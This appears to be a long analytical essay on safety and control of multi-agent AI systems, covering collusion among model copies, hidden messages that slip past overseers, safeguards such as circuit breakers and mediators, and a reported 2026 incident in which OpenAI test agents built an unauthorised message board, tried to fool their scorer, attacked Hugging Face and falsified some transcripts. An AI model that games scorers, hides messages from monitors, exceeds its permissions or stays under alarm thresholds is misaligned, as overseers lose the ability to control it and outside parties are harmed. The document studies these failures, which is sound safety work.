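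Drexler points out that good engineering tends to produce the right-hand column anyway. Engineers who want better answers would have several different systems make proposals and several others criticise them. They would use fixed systems that remember nothing from one problem to the next, and give each only the information its task requires. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy components to such a design can make the whole safer.

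The argument is persuasive for the case he describes, in which engineers control everything each system sees. It applies to less of what people now build, because workers that persist between tasks and message one another directly have both memory and repeated dealings. The veto rule matters here too, since a conspiracy has to include all three critics if any one of them can stop an order, but only two if stopping it takes a majority.

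Reading the messages between agents would help if the messages mean what they appear to mean. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. Without special training, GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Both models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether models would do this unprompted. Success rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Paraphrasing every message might destroy the hidden part, but watermarks, which work in a similar way, have survived paraphrasing surprisingly well.

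### Copies of one base model

Many of today's agents run on the same base model, so a developer can correct every agent in such an ecology at once by changing that model, which was never possible in Minsky's society of mindless parts. If the model handles delivery times badly, retraining it once will change the buyer, the critics and all five ward agents. Copies of a model also tend to start with the same conventions. In the driving experiment, the two untrained copies cleared the road in 38 of 40 simulations.

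The same arrangement gives the agents' errors a common cause. Suppose the three critics are copies that share a blind spot, so that whenever one misses a harmful order, all do. Then 200 of the 1,000 harmful orders get through instead of 8, and changing the voting rule makes no difference. Real copies would probably fall between these two cases, because they have different instructions and their outputs are partly random.

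The difference between two agents is a matter of degree. Donald Hobson, in a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, lists nine grades of similarity between AI systems. The most similar systems are bit-for-bit identical, and the least similar differ in design. In between, from more to less alike, are copies of one network with separate memories, networks that have diverged from a common ancestor through training, and networks of one design that started from different random numbers. By this scale, a hospital that gives three copies of a model three different job titles has added very little diversity.

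Copies of the same agent cannot meet Drexler's condition that agents be dissimilar, and they weaken some of his other conditions. Having many agents is a safeguard because a conspiracy has to recruit each one, but a thousand copies may need no recruiting because they reason alike. Defectors become rarer for the same reason. Keeping the agents ignorant of one another also achieves less, since a copy can predict another copy's choice by considering what it would do itself.

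Philosophers have worked out where such reasoning leads. The two hospitals hoarded because each agent took the other's choice as fixed. (They scored 3 each for joint restraint and 1 each for joint hoarding, while a lone hoarder scored 4 and left the other with 0.) But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and believes with probability *q* that the two will choose alike. Its expected scores are then

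restraint: 3*q*

hoarding: *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*

Restraint is better whenever *q* is above two thirds, and it is easy to believe that *q* is that high when the other agent is a copy. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning as a way for similar agents to avoid conflict, and here it would help both hospitals. It could do harm between a buyer and a critic that want the same thing, because the critic might approve a bad order if it expects its copy to do the same for it in that position.

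Drexler considers a worst case of this sort, in which nearly isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and decide to collude. He replies that they would also infer, correctly, that systems unlike themselves exist, some acting as hostile judges, and would see that deception was too risky. In a team of copies this second inference would be false, so his argument gives a hospital more reason to add one critic with a different origin than ten more copies. Copies would not necessarily conspire, since they would need a shared objective that conflicts with people's, and copies of an honest model might just as reliably agree to report the truth.

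### Retraining a population

In *AGIs as collectives*, written before teams of language models were common, Ngo (2020) asks whether a group of AIs would be safer than a single AI that could do the same intellectual work. He imagines members that are each generally intelligent and fairly similar, perhaps copies of one another, unlike Drexler's services, which have different, bounded tasks. Developers train the members individually, and the members cooperate because it is in their interest.

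Ngo thinks such a group might be easier to interpret, because its members have to communicate in a standard language, while the parts of one mind may develop private ones. Engineers could help by limiting how much the members can send. Hobson objects that a tight limit encourages compression, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. Agents that write to each other in English avoid the worst of this problem, although the experiment on hidden messages suggests that their English could still carry hidden information.

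A group can also reorganise itself more easily than a single mind, because training fits the parts of one mind tightly together. This helps the group solve problems, but it makes the rules that connect its agents a less secure place for alignment. If the ward agents can rewrite the ledger to improve the flow of vials, they can also remove the limit that protects the fifth ward.

The largest difference Ngo finds is in retraining. A developer who wants a single AI to have a new goal can train it on the new objective in the same way as on the old one. With a group, the developer has to decide which members deserve the credit or blame for a joint result. This is awkward in the case of the empty reserve. One natural test is whether the shortage would have happened without a given agent. If any one of the five draws is removed, the other four add up to exactly 100 per cent, so by this test each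 agent is fully to blame. Penalising everyone equally is no better, because it also punishes a sixth agent that drew nothing.

Ngo, citing work by Sunehag and colleagues, adds that an agent learning a new skill may disrupt the others. Suppose one ward's agent starts lending its spare vials. Until the others learn to expect the loans, they order duplicates, and the group's score falls from 10 to 7. Training then discourages lending, although the score would have risen to 12 once the agents had adjusted. If the agents are copies of a shared base model, the developer doesn't have to decide which network to update, but still has to work out which of the copies' actions to encourage.

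Ngo is torn on whether a group would pursue goals more or less single-mindedly than a single agent. Members with different goals may hold one another back, or competition between them may drive the group towards dangerous behaviour. Poor methods of retraining would make it hard to know how to intervene. He concludes that safety depends mostly on how developers train the members. If the group and the single agent are trained the same way, he doesn't know which design to prefer.

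### The same models alone and in groups

Researchers have since begun to compare models working alone with the same models working in groups. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tests five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with safety guidelines. The groups achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but followed the guidelines less well. The researchers used three organisational structures and sampled 90 configurations, so this result is unlikely to come from one unusual team arrangement.

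A company that measured only the business goals would prefer the group and would not notice that it behaved worse. But because the researchers chose tasks in which the two aims conflict, the experiment doesn't show that groups behave worse in ordinary work, where the aims may coincide. The group's better business results and worse behavior may also have the same cause. An agent that pursues a business goal harder will come into conflict with the guidelines more often, and a single agent that put more effort into the goal might do the same.

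*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines why such gaps arise in cooperative teams whose members are each aligned. It concludes that teams need awareness of the whole system's safety goals and authority to pursue them. Awareness failed when the hospital's orchestrator asked a worker for the cheapest antibiotic without mentioning shortages. Authority would fail if a second worker noticed the nine-day delivery but could not stop the order. The remedy therefore involves both the agents, which each need awareness, and the rules connecting them, which determine authority. The paper also warns that operators can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of its members, and that a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on the next.

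This advice is in tension with Drexler's. He would give each system only what its task requires, partly so that systems know too little about their situation to conspire. The two can perhaps be combined, because an agent can be told a safety goal without being told which other agents are involved. The worker that looks for suppliers could know that the antibiotic must never run out without knowing which agent will check its answer.

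Discussion can change moral judgments as well as business decisions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), three agents discussed a moral dilemma over several rounds, and each then reflected in private, which helps to distinguish a real change of judgment from a show of agreement. The groups made more utilitarian judgments than single models did, meaning they were more willing to accept a harm for a greater total benefit. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what people asked for. A hospital that wanted to save as many patients as possible might welcome the change, while a developer who had trained the model never to sacrifice one patient for others would not. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), a position paper, raises the more serious concern that agents that tend to agree could all adopt the values of a single member.

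A group can acquire a bias that none of its members shows alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on experiments in which groups of language models had to settle on a shared convention and became biased, although the individual agents were not. A toy case shows one way this could happen. Suppose agents must agree on a name for a drug, A or B, and each is equally likely to start with either. When two agents disagree, the one using B has a 60 per cent chance of switching, and the one using A has a 40 per cent chance. Each such meeting adds 0.2 users of A on average, so a large group will almost certainly end up using A. Testing each agent's first choice would show an even split, because the bias is in how agents respond to disagreement, which an agent never encounters on its own.

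### Paying twenty copies to move

If groups need their own alignment work, changing the agents' incentives is an obvious place to begin. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether a slightly larger incentive produces slightly better behaviour in groups of 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment.

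The agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position *k* pays

*g* × (12 − |*k* − 12|)

which is nothing at position 0 and rises to a peak of 12*g* at position 12. The experimenter wants the agents at position 0, and pays a bonus of γ there. Agents also earn something for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian calls the group's distance from position 0 its misalignment, and predicted that it would be proportional to *Vg*/γ, where *V* measures how widely the agents spread out. Doubling the bonus should then halve the misalignment, if the spread stays the same.

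The prediction applies only to groups that stay spread out, and none did. In all 72 runs the agents bunched together so tightly that Qian's rules gave the verdict "cannot answer". The average distances from position 0 show what happened instead:

| Bonus γ at position 0 | Peak pays 3 | Peak pays 8.4 | Peak pays 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

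Whenever the bonus was larger than the peak payment, every agent was at position 0 in every measured round. Otherwise, the groups nearly always gathered at or near the peak. Chance also affected the outcome under some conditions. With a bonus of 6 and a peak payment of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0.

Qian infers that changing an incentive either moves such a group to a different state or does nothing measurable. This may be true of these groups, but much of it can be explained without group effects. A single agent that chose the best-paid position would also switch when the bonus passed the peak, and Qian ran no single agents for comparison. The run that ended at position 0 is more interesting, because the payment for matching one's neighbours could keep a group wherever its early choices put it. The positions also have no moral content,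 so the experiment can't show whether incentives would overcome a model's training against doing harm.

A follow-up that Qian labels exploratory needs similarly careful interpretation. From the same starting conditions, raising γ by 0.5 did not help, while lowering *g* by 0.5 moved all eight runs to position 0. Although both parameters changed by 0.5, raising γ added 0.5 to the bonus, while lowering *g* cut the peak payment from 8.4 to 2.4.

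In a separate test, the agents bet against one another on an uncertain outcome, and the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs. The market rewarded knowledge, regardless of how the agents might use the money. Another of these markets included two copies with identical information, which should have finished equally rich but did not in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so if chance led the copies to bet differently in a single round, one of them could be permanently ruined. This is a small study by one independent researcher, using one model in very simple worlds. Even so, it is a useful warning for a hospital that tests its base model once and then runs five copies, because agents with the same weights and information can still divide resources so unequally that one ward gets none.

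## Where control can be located

Alignment can fail inside the agents, in the rules that connect them, or in the system as a whole. When it does, the hospital depends on control, which consists of four operations: learning what the system is pursuing, changing that goal, stopping the system, and tracing responsibility for a result. A design that makes one of these easy can make another hard. The table applies the four operations to each of the four versions of the pharmacy, after an order from the nine-day supplier has left the hospital without its antibiotic.

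| | Classical planner | End-to-end trained network | Orchestrator and workers | Market of simple agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn what it is pursuing** | Fairly easy. The goal store lists both aims, although other components decide what counts as stock. | Hard. No line states the aim, so staff have to infer it from test orders. | Easy for the orchestrator, which has instructions in English. A worker may have received only part of them. | Indirect. Staff can read the reward rule, but the surviving agents' habits may differ from it. |
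| **Change it** | Edit a line, and the next order reflects the edit. | Retrain the network, then test it again for side effects. | Rewrite the instructions and make sure they reach every active worker. | Change the reward, then wait for the old agents to go bankrupt. |
| **Stop it** | Halt one process. | Halt one process. | Halt the orchestrator and every task that it or its workers have delegated. | Suspend the auction. If the traders run on separate computers, halt each one. |
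| **Trace responsibility** | Check the goal, the forecast and the calculation behind the order. | Repeat the order with altered inputs and see which of them matter. | Follow the messages back to the assignment that left out the delivery limit. | Payments show who acted, but the cause may be a reward rule that every agent served. |

The planner does best here, partly because an ordinary ordering program has no model of its own settings and so can't foresee an edit to them. A planner that could foresee an edit might have reason to prevent it, and its goals would then be easier to read than to change. A single language model with written instructions falls between the first two columns. A pharmacist can read and rewrite the model's instructions, but has to test how its trained habits affect the way it responds to them.

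Halting a process may be simple, but the hospital still needs antibiotics. If it stops the system with 140 vials left, the stock will last seven days and the usual supplier takes five to deliver, so staff have two days to find the fault. They are more likely to stop the system in time if a person can take over the ordering.

### Patchwork AGI

Most safety methods assume there is one system to test and correct. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what control would require if there were no single system. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In the paper's example, an orchestrator has to produce a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third runs calculations on them. The orchestrator then combines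 the results into a report that no single agent could have written.

The argument is mainly economic. A leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often use cheaper models that are good enough, and developers have reason to build specialists. Shared communication standards let these specialists find and hire one another, perhaps without a central orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that single models had uneven abilities and struggled with long tasks. That point described models in 2025 and becomes less persuasive as single models improve. The cost argument would still hold as long as specialists remained cheaper.

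Some members of the network could be people. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents may have no comparable release point. It could gain skills gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Other signs would be new collaborations that produce new abilities, and stable, heavily connected groups of agents, which they call "intelligence cores".

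The financial team already shows the first sign in one field, so applying this sign depends almost entirely on how many fields are enough, which the paper doesn't specify. An observer would also have to test the members separately to know that the network had done something they could not.

### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues would regulate such a network in four layers, roughly as governments regulate financial markets. The first layer, market design, sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. Baseline agent safety sets standards that each agent must meet before entering. Monitoring is meant to detect dangers that the rules and standards miss, and regulation adds legal liability, insurance and international agreements from outside the market.

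No single layer has to be reliable if the layers mostly fail independently. But four layers add little protection if the same events get past all of them, as with the three critics that shared a blind spot.

Insulation is part of the market design. Complete isolation would give the strongest protection, but a buying agent that can't contact a supplier can't buy anything. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer an enclosure in which operators define, monitor and restrict every input and output. This still leaves what they call the leakage problem, because the market is valuable for its effects on the real world, and every channel that allows those effects is also a possible way out of the enclosure. They propose that people check payments and other consequential actions, but admit that a capable system might manipulate these people or send them more than they could check.

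Incentives are meant to make safe behaviour profitable. Safety checks take time and computing, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, as the careful buyer did in the pharmacy that paid for savings. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They would also charge agents for harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a higher fee, because it makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. They accept that duplication is sometimes useful, as when a second ward in the pharmacy example confirms the first ward's report of a late delivery.

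A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts agents when a measure of risk passes a threshold. It could do anything from slowing one agent to pausing all nonessential activity. Suppose the 20 hospitals' breaker trips when any agent orders more than 100 vials in an hour. Twenty agents that order 95 each can take 1,900 vials without tripping it. A limit on the total would catch them, but it would also trip during an epidemic, when the hospitals most need the drug. Because agents may learn to stay just below a threshold, Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. This makes the breaker harder to exploit, but it also makes planning harder for well-behaved agents.

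Each agent, including any created by another agent, would also have an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. The hospital could then find the company behind a bad order even if the agent that placed it was created by another agent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it may be hard to say which agent caused a joint result. They compare a group of agents to a firm, which the law can hold liable without singling out an employee. This could settle who pays for the shortage, but the hospital would still have to find out what to repair.

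Stopping an agent may leave its delegated work running. Suppose the pharmacy's orchestrator has delegated jobs to three workers, each of which has delegated parts of its job to three more. If a pharmacist halts only the orchestrator, 12 agents continue, and one of them may be about to confirm an order. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that an agent starts or delegates, so that authorised overseers can stop all of it and safely restart it if the alarm was false. The tracking must be very reliable, because if each delegation has an independent one-in-20 chance of being missed, the record of all 12 will be complete only 54 per cent of the time.

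### A more governable substrate?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They argue that people would have to align an opaque process inside a single AGI, whereas they can see and regulate the interactions between agents in a market.

Using separate agents does give engineers some places to apply control. The hospital can log every message between the stock agent and the buying agent. It can let a worker search for prices without letting it place orders, and slow one connection while leaving the others alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code could request sensitive data only through a slow, monitored gateway. If a single network handled both stock and buying, engineers would have no such connection to restrict.

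But the comparison favours the market too much. A single AGI also acts through tools and payments outside itself, and the hospital could log its orders, cap its spending and require approval for large purchases. A multi-agent system also lets people see how the agents divide the work. If an engineer replaces one opaque network with ten, each of the ten is still opaque, but people can watch the connections between them. There are nine connections if one of the ten is an orchestrator that relays every message, and 45 if any agent can message any other.

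The agents' messages may not reveal their reasons either. Suppose the buying agent reports that it chose the cheapest approved supplier. The log proves that it sent this message, and the price list may prove that the message was true. Neither shows whether the agent knew about the nine-day delivery and ignored it. That matters to a pharmacist deciding whether to correct a record or replace the agent.

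The number of messages is another difficulty. If 600 agents each send ten messages an hour, and a person can check two a minute, the hospitals need 50 people reading at all times. Tomašev and colleagues expect to need automated monitors, possibly including weaker AI systems that oversee stronger ones, and say that researchers do not yet fully understand how safe this is. Agents can also use channels that nobody records, where the monitors would not see their messages.

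These safeguards also need a central operator to run the register of identities, the ledger and the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. An ecology with no central goal may therefore need a central authority to be governable, and that authority can be a single point of failure, as a goal store can.

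### Trading rules under attack

Many of these measures are still proposals, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, but researchers have begun to test similar ones. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from every unit of the other two that it consumed, so it had to trade. It could also cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen prompted each agent to maximise its own utility and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

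The agents could always talk to one another. Ng and Shen compared this arrangement with seven others that each added one formal rule. Each market ran for 200 rounds. Programs that always cheated joined in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The last column gives the average total utility of an honest agent over all rounds.

| Rule added | How it works | Honest agents' utility |
|---|---|---|
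| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides hand it over | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop bad partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Partners sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone can see each agent's record | 1,105 |
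| Judicial | Victims pay a fee to file complaints | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Once both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, and using the mediator costs nothing. The agents used it for 57.8 per cent of their trades. Honest agents earned slightly more in each successive quarter of the run, even as more cheats arrived, whereas they earned less without any rule.

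Four of the seven rules left honest agents worse off than they were when they could only talk. Contracting is the clearest case of a gate that reduces usefulness. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Some refused to sign because they saw the penalty as a risk, and those who signed still broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

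Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on the same language model, and rewrote the saboteurs' instructions five times to make them more damaging. The most effective version spread suspicion between honest partners and sent them many tempting offers. It reduced honest agents' utility to 1,350, 13.3 per cent less than with the simple cheats. Ng and Shen conclude that such attacks can weaken the mechanism but not break it.

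This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent, about as much as the strongest version lowered it. Ng and Shen think the first version helped by giving honest agents more partners to trade with, but chance could account for some of the difference. Their definition of robustness also requires a comparison with a market that faces the same attack without a mechanism, but they ran the saboteurs only against mediation. Positive utility is weak evidence of robustness too, since honest agents stayed well above zero against the simple cheats even without a formal rule.

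The mediator also protects only the two parties to a trade. It would ensure that the new supplier delivered 200 vials for £1,600 in nine days, as agreed, but the hospital would still run out. The simulated agents could not tamper with the mediator because it was part of the program that ran the simulation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another.

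The agents could all reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. An agent stuck on its task left a request for help there. Others found the request and replied, and the service became a message board.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. (METR took no payment. It agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, but OpenAI defined the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report.)

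Keeping 1,200 agents apart means separating 719,400 pairs. A single service that every agent can read from and write to connects all of them, even if engineers have isolated the agents' own computers. A monitor that covered only approved connections would have detected almost none of this group, because its members were not supposed to be connected.

Closing the agents' channel did not remove their tendency to look for one. Agents had been leaving each other notes on a board since May, and early in July their activity made the service fail. OpenAI took it offline, and rebuilding it wiped the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had started a new board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI believes that agents learned to communicate this way by generalising from other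 training in which it had allowed them to work together.

Reading the agents' instructions would not have revealed what the group was pursuing. Each agent was told to exploit one program through one specified weakness. Many of these tasks were probably impossible, and 93 per cent of those discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR found that, in the days before the attack, most activity on the board went into finding a general way to fool the automatic scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. They thought it checked their methods as well as their answers. OpenAI's version did not check methods, so they could already have passed with answers obtained by cheating.

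The group had some organisation but no single controller. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it. Agents also agreed on words for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing it. These conventions sometimes worked, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before it went ahead. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is stronger evidence of a group goal than anything in Baum's market. But most of the agents had the same problem with their tasks, so a general way to cheat would also have helped each of them individually.

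The agents' own alignment gave partial protection. A few recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Another paused because it had no permission to act on an outside company's systems, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack.

Several of OpenAI's safeguards were missing at once. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities, and its monitors of the agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement in hindsight, after using what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitors. It also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold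 when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Both results suggest that extra safeguards would have helped, but safeguards can't fail independently if one decision, to treat the work as an internal test, removes several of them.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In July, most of the agents on the new board stopped at about the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. It now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they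 can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the new board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, and at that rate they would post about 200 in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims eventually to make such shutdowns automatic.

Tracing the events was possible but slow. METR had the agents' written reasoning and could match nearly every message it checked to the agent that wrote it, which supports the claim that interactions between agents leave useful evidence. But reading every message and file would take a person more than 580 hours at half a minute each, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. About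 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although the only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests.

These records show who did what, but not why training produced agents that would do it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that investigating the root causes could take weeks or months. Such questions were outside the scope of METR's work at OpenAI.

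Every agent belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to identify a particular one to know which company should answer for the attack. In a market with hundreds of owners, knowing who was responsible would depend on reliable identities. Even on the message board, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. But METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.
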